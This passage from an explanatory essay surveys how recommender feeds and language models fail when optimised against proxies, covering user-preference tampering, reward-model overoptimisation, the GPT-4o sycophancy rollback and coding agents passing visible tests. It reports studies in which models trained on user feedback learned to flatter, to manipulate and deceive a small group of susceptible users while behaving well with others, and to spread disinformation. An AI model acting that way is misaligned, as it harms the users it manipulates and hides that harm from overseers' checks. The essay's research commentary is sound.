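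A rule that banned influence would also ban much that people value. If the example used piano lessons, which a beginner dislikes and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, yet most people would approve of the change in preferences. The two cases differ in facts that the numbers don't capture, such as whether anyone was deceived. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

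This weakens satisfaction surveys as a check on a feed's proxy, because a survey is independent of clicks only if the feed has not changed what satisfies people. If Bob gives every conspiracy video five stars, his conversion would count as an improvement on YouTube's survey measure. Asking him beforehand what he would like to become interested in would give a second standard for judging the change, though he might sincerely change his mind.

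### Long-run objectives in deployed feeds

Some companies already train recommenders with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries Russell. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta, among others, and report that this training has significantly improved the performance of real recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to Horizon, Facebook's software platform for reinforcement learning.

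The YouTube ranker that Wu and colleagues described is among the clearest cases. It counts satisfaction over a series of watches, so it could in principle gain from a quick change in a user's taste, but a change that took a year to raise satisfaction would barely count. The ranking that X published in 2026 is closer to the myopic kind, because it scores each post only by the user's predicted reactions to that post.

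A large platform's recommender may also have difficulty learning the strategy, even if its objective rewards doing so. One video has a tiny effect on what somebody watches months later, and that effect is hard to separate from those of holidays, exams and job changes. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because the learning problem is too hard. However, platforms have billions of records to learn from, so this difficulty gives only limited reassurance.

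### The bedtime campaign that kept people awake

A recommender can turn a temporary change in behaviour into a lasting one even without a long-run objective. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The increase stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared.

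The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the campaign group. After the campaign, the increase in total use fell to about 1% and lasted six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed tastes the recommender had missed. On their account, the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data to correct this. The campaign supplied that data, and the system changed what it recommended. Games, anime and sports took up more of the feed, and books and current affairs took up less. The categories that gained most tended to be popular with people who already watched a lot of celebrity content.

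If this account is right, the recommender used people's responses to a bedtime message to predict what would keep them watching. This served its objective but worked against the campaign's purpose. It differs from the process Russell describes, because the system would have found existing tastes rather than created new ones. The system also didn't plan the change, since the platform's staff had chosen to promote the videos.

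The randomised comparison is good evidence that the campaign raised use, but the reason is less certain. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and celebrity entertainment from 2.03% to 2.06%. Shifts this small are unlikely to explain a 15% rise in late-night viewing by themselves, so Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also became better at choosing videos within each category. They report the largest gains in celebrity content among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

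Habit is another possible explanation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people who were paid to use their phones less kept up part of the reduction after the payments ended. A week of later nights could likewise outlast the campaign, and the mix of videos might then change simply because people watch different things at 3 a.m. The researchers who studied the campaign object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. They also found no increase in live-stream viewing, which counts against a general habit of staying up on the app, though the habit could be limited to the short-video feed.

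The size of the effect is another reason for a second experiment. Only about 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they must have nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw them. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so its results don't show how much harm the extra viewing did.

To separate habit from learning, the platform could repeat the campaign but exclude some users' responses from the data it uses to update their recommendations. If those users' late-night use stayed just as high, the recommender's learning could not be the main cause.

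### What would count as proof

Nobody has shown that a live feed shifts people's preferences because doing so increases later engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and the bedtime campaign does not provide that measurement. Sceptics can fairly object that researchers built the vulnerable users into the simulations by hand. But outsiders cannot inspect or rerun a platform's training, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that there are none.

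Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in a way that could form the basis of a test. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where its recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. The definition doesn't depend on what the system intends. No company can train a recommender in such a world, but it could approximate the comparison by training two rankers on the same records. One would learn from what each user did later. For the other, engineers would replace that later behaviour with the behaviour of a similar user who had seen something else, which would break the link between a recommendation and its consequences.

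The company would also have to measure tastes directly, since the two rankers might differ only because the first had learned to avoid clickbait. It could randomly assign users to the two rankers for several months and show everyone the same small, random selection of videos at the beginning and the end. Existing tastes that the recommender had missed should show up in users' responses to the first selection, while new ones would show up only in their responses to the second.

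The evidence would support Russell if the first ranker initially got fewer clicks than it could have, its users' tastes then shifted towards subjects that made them easier to please, and its clicks rose as a result. The company could also ask users before the experiment whether they would welcome such a change, and afterwards whether they did. Someone who had dreaded becoming absorbed in celebrity feuds might later say he enjoyed them, and the company would have to decide which answer to count.

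## How failures change as optimisation grows stronger

On the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit their influence on readers. More capable systems may therefore do more harm, and the same could be true of specification failures in general. The effects should differ depending on whether a system becomes more capable by predicting its proxy more accurately, selecting harder for high proxy values, or gaining a wider range of actions.

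Prediction errors sometimes protect users, as when a poor click predictor puts the good video first. Better prediction makes the failure worse by removing these errors, until the predictions are perfect and there are no errors left to remove.

Stronger optimisation means choosing from more candidates or training for longer on the same reward. The most clickable of ten videos is probably fairly ordinary, but the most clickable of ten million has an extreme score. Whether that video is good depends on what makes videos score so high.

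A system with a wider range of actions may find ways of scoring well that nobody has tried. A feed can only rank what people have already posted, whereas a language model can write something new. Past records of how the proxy and the goal move together are least useful in these untried cases.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose each video has a true value to viewers, and the ranking score equals that value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what a high score is worth in such a case:

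expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

The variances of value and error are equal here, so on average half of a video's score is value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 100 videos has an expected value of about 1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7. Choosing from more videos still helps viewers, but the score exceeds the value by a growing amount.

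The errors could instead be rare and large. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 videos in 1,000, but the remaining one has a fault that inflates its score, perhaps because its owner bought fake clicks. Even the smallest fault adds more to the score than any ordinary difference in value, and faults vary so much in size that the largest in a batch is far larger than the rest.

| Videos to choose from | Score of the winner, bell-curve error | Value of the winner, bell-curve error | Value of the winner, rare large faults |
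|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0 |

A batch of 100 videos usually contains none with a faulty score, so the top-ranked video is usually the best one. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the one with the largest fault ranks first. Because the fault is unrelated to quality, that video is on average no better than one chosen at random. An engineer who compared the two scoring methods on batches of 100 would prefer the one with rare faults, even though it is useless for choosing from batches of 10,000.

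Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Error is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, raising the score required for selection eventually brings the expected value of the selected items back to the average for all items. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising.

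Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot's behaviour, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If one response in 1,000 scores a million and the other 999 are unchanged, the average score rises by 1,000. The KL divergence stays small because, under a heavy tail, the original chatbot would also have produced such responses occasionally.

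The reward models they tested seemed safe from this. Scores from two open models mostly followed a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains, from text the original chatbot would almost never have written.

Feeds may be less safe because their errors may be heavy-tailed. In 2019, a few Facebook posts had ranking scores millions of times the typical score. These were total scores rather than errors, but if part of such a score comes from one quarrel spreading through millions of reshares, the error will be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward prevents the problem with heavy-tailed errors. However, the system can then no longer rank posts that reach the limit against one another.

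The proof that light-tailed errors are harmless also assumes that error and value are independent. This is doubtful for a feed, where a misleading title inflates clicks and lowers satisfaction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when value and error are both light-tailed, and they give an example with heavy-tailed error in which optimising the proxy further does harm.

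### Leaving out something people care about

An objective can also fail without any random error, because it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a content recommender as their example. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Screen space and attention are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

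With an invented starting point, the results might look like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves matters, because diversity and well-being are plentiful and the two goods in its objective are scarce. After the halfway point it keeps reducing diversity and well-being, which its objective omits, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. A weaker system that stopped partway would have served them better.

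Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such harm is certain under three conditions. First, the objective must leave out at least one thing people care about. Second, the things people care about must compete, so that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Third, at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. In the table, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. The general result allows well-being to fall without limit, in which case the total could too. The result holds whichever attributes the designers include and whatever method the system uses.

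The second condition is the one to check in a real case. If a platform's proxy ignored page loading speed, and faster loading did not reduce clicks, maximising clicks would not slow loading. The condition fits the ordering of a feed fairly well, because attention to one post takes attention from another.

Their most practical remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step, the designers include whatever they would currently gain most from improving, and they switch once something else becomes scarcer. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the designers' corrections. Platforms already do something like this when they adjust their weights, but Facebook took 14 months to stop rewarding angry reactions after the change was first proposed. The designers must also notice when well-being falls, even though they left it out of the objective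 because it was hard to measure. An occasional survey could be enough to detect a fall, even if it provides too little data to rank posts.

### Experiments with stronger optimisers

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether capability makes failures worse. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game, using nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

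Larger agents generally earned more of the flawed reward. In five of the nine cases they did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the decline was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes but the reward was high average speed. Small agents merged their car onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars a little, and their behaviour gave no warning of what larger agents would do. Above a certain size, the agents parked the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway moved faster while the passengers in the parked car made no progress.

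The two rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so checking that the proxy tracked the goal would have been reassuring. The type of flaw seemed to matter more. As agents grew, results worsened for only one of the four rewards that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, compared with four of the five that measured a substitute or covered only part of the system. This may suggest that a platform should worry more about what its formula omits than about whether a reply is worth 5 points or 13.5. But nine cases are few, and one of the apparently harmless weightings caused harm when the researchers trained the agent for longer instead of making it larger.

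Greater capability also helped in one case. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to score points. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), learned from 90,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then optimised against these imperfect copies. One method was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For that method the true score followed a simple curve:

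true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks when d equals α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline.

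The fall after the peak matters because the bell-curve example has no such fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection then produces answers far longer than anybody wants.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the true score peaked higher. Increasing the chatbot's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters improved its initial answers but reduced the gains from optimisation. The true score still peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was about the same. The researchers had expected the larger chatbot to exploit the reward model's flaws sooner. They compared only two chatbot sizes, and they warn that neither chatbot was powerful enough to manipulate the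 reward model deliberately.

### What later work has changed

Those experiments used models that are now small and old, but later work supports the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form as the one for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the true score fell more noticeably when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels. In some runs, however, the true score stayed flat or fell at first, then rose suddenly as selection grew stronger.

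Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more data can postpone the peak. With M human comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they show that under simplifying assumptions the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Optimisation beyond about log M is therefore wasted or harmful. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judges and supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to smaller reward models. The formula fitted the results closely, and much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the gain grows slowly in both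 forms.

These results should concern any platform that hopes to correct its feed with survey answers, because a hundred times as many answers would allow less than a hundred times the gain. The results also suggest a test. A platform could split users into groups, rank their feeds from 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates per slot, and ask each group how satisfied it was with what it saw. If satisfaction rose from 10 to 100 and fell at 1,000, the platform would have found the peak of its curve and could stay at 100 candidates while it looked for a better objective.

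Newer studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models exploit their rewards more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities" and grow further as models gain autonomy. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives this some support. In one of its test environments, models visibly exploited the reward only above a certain size, once they could also predict what the flawed evaluator would accept.

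By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller failures in stronger models. It gives coding agents a written specification and visible tests, then checks the finished program with hidden tests. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests. The gap between their visible and hidden scores was therefore smaller, though even the strongest model still had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that larger models exploited their rewards less. The lowest rate of exploitation was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design and clean data. Under a worse design, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour at every model size.

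Much of the disagreement may come from what the systems learned apart from the reward. The traffic agents in the experiments by Pan and colleagues learned about commuting only through the reward, so extra capability could serve only the reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what software is for, and a stronger one can often infer what a test was meant to check. Whether it uses that information depends on its training, and further training on the visible tests alone would not encourage it to. SpecBench also compares models that differ in many ways besides capability, so the smaller gap may partly reflect better training by their developers.

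### When the system writes the content

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. This was an unusually clear public example of a proxy failing in a system that writes its own content. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

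OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

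OpenAI's checks before release relied on much the same signals. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

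This was a specification failure, judged by what the company did once it was shown the gap. OpenAI withdrew a model that its users had rated well and promised to block future releases over such behaviour even when user tests look good. It also faced public embarrassment, so the withdrawal is only partial evidence of its motives. Its account of the cause is an early assessment, and it published no measurements separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. YouTube and its critics have argued for years over whether long-term satisfaction is a good enough proxy.

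Controlled experiments later confirmed that people can prefer answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. Training a model on such ratings would reward flattery. The experiments measured participants' stated willingness to repair the relationship, not whether they did so.

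Flattery is easy to notice when a system flatters everyone, but manipulation aimed at a few users is harder to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

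Ordinary quality checks are much weaker when a model manipulates only a few users. If it manipulates 2% of them, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and average satisfaction would look excellent. A feed can also treat each user differently, but it has to find suitable posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply to suit a particular person's weakness. Williams and colleagues tried using other language models to filter out bad responses during training, which helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The researchers decided how susceptible the users would be, as in the simulations of recommenders that shift their users' tastes, so the results show what training can find rather than how common such users are.

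Competition can produce similar behaviour even when nobody wants it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with a 188.6% increase in disinformation, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The size of that increase may partly reflect a low starting level, and the audiences were also language models. Still, the Polish and Spanish parties that adapted to Facebook's formula had to work out by hand what it rewarded. A party with a model trained on engagement could do so faster, and the ranking would then favour its most successful attempts.

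In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systems that are rewarded for outcomes, whatever actions produced them. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe in this model, just as an untrained robot falls over and lies there. An extremely capable robot with a poor objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives good results, much like stopping at the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

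The proof assumes a system that knows its environment well enough to find the best possible plan. A feed that ranks a few hundred posts is far less capable than that, and engineers also keep changing its objective. The argument is more relevant to a future system that could write posts, choose who sees them and run its own experiments for months without anyone revising its reward.

### Large models in feed ranking

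Ranking systems have been adopting methods from language models, mostly to improve prediction. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters that treat a person's history of actions much as a language model treats a sequence of words. They report a 12.4% improvement in live tests on a platform with billions of users, and find that the models keep improving as more computing power is used to train them.

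X made a similar change in the system that it published on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the old ranking depended on hand-written rules and complex groupings of users, and a post could gain an audience gradually over several hours. The new ranking responds to engagement immediately. X describes the core of the new system as a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) adapted from Grok-1, a model that xAI released. In May, X added a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run, along with new components for analysing content, placing advertisements and finding posts.

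The objective is still engagement, because the transformer only supplies the predictions that go into the weighted sum. It is "Grok-based" in that it uses a language model's design to predict replies, but it doesn't read each post and judge its merits as a chatbot might. People still choose the weights, and in August they cut the one for replies.

A better engagement predictor should therefore help X's users when they engage with posts they value, but make the feed worse for them when they engage with posts they don't. If the pattern in the 2023 audit of Twitter's feed persisted, better prediction would make users happier with the ranked feed as a whole but less happy with its political posts. The faster response may also matter, because a post can now reach a large audience before anyone reviews it. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, corrections work only if the system changes things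 slowly compared with the people correcting it.

### Why capability might help

The strongest reason for optimism is that companies chose crude proxies partly because better ones were too expensive. Platforms can record clicks on every post at no extra cost, but they could never have had a thoughtful person judge each of billions of posts. Language models make an approximation of that judgement affordable. The model Piccardi and colleagues used could check a feed for hostility in about three seconds. A ranker could use the same ability to assess whether a post explains something, whether its title is misleading, or whether this user would be glad tomorrow to have read it.

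Improving a score's accuracy can also help more than selecting from more items. If a score and the true value both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 100 items will, on average, exceed the mean true value by about 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation between the two. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and survey answers. If those answers were the goal, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 posts would gain about 0.5 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.4 would double the gain. With the old predictions, the platform would have to choose from more than two million posts to gain as much.

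Gao and colleagues' results support this argument, because larger reward models gave higher peaks. SpecBench's results also support it, because stronger coding models were better at inferring the purpose of their tests. The argument also applies to moderation by models that can read a whole conversation.

However, a predicted judgement is still a proxy. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested relied on such predictions, and it had no clear effect on polarization or on users' experience. Authors would also start writing to raise their predicted scores. If a model rewards posts that seem thoughtful, people will use other models to produce such posts, and the ranking will select those that best exploit the first model's mistakes. Unlike clicks, which come from people, the predictions come from a model whose mistakes may be the same on every post and easy for an author to find. A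 platform could reduce this risk by regularly comparing the model's predictions with the judgements of people who had time to reflect, especially for the highest-scoring posts, where selection concentrates the errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh judgements in several rounds would raise the true score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The company must also want the better specification. A model that can predict what users will regret tomorrow can equally well predict what they will watch tonight, and the same engineers decide which prediction goes into the score. When engagement was the only signal available for every post, a company could say that it had no alternative. That defence weakens as the alternative becomes cheaper. If a platform can afford to assess whether its users would be glad of a post but still ranks by replies, its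 choice looks more like the result of a conflict of interest than of a bad proxy.
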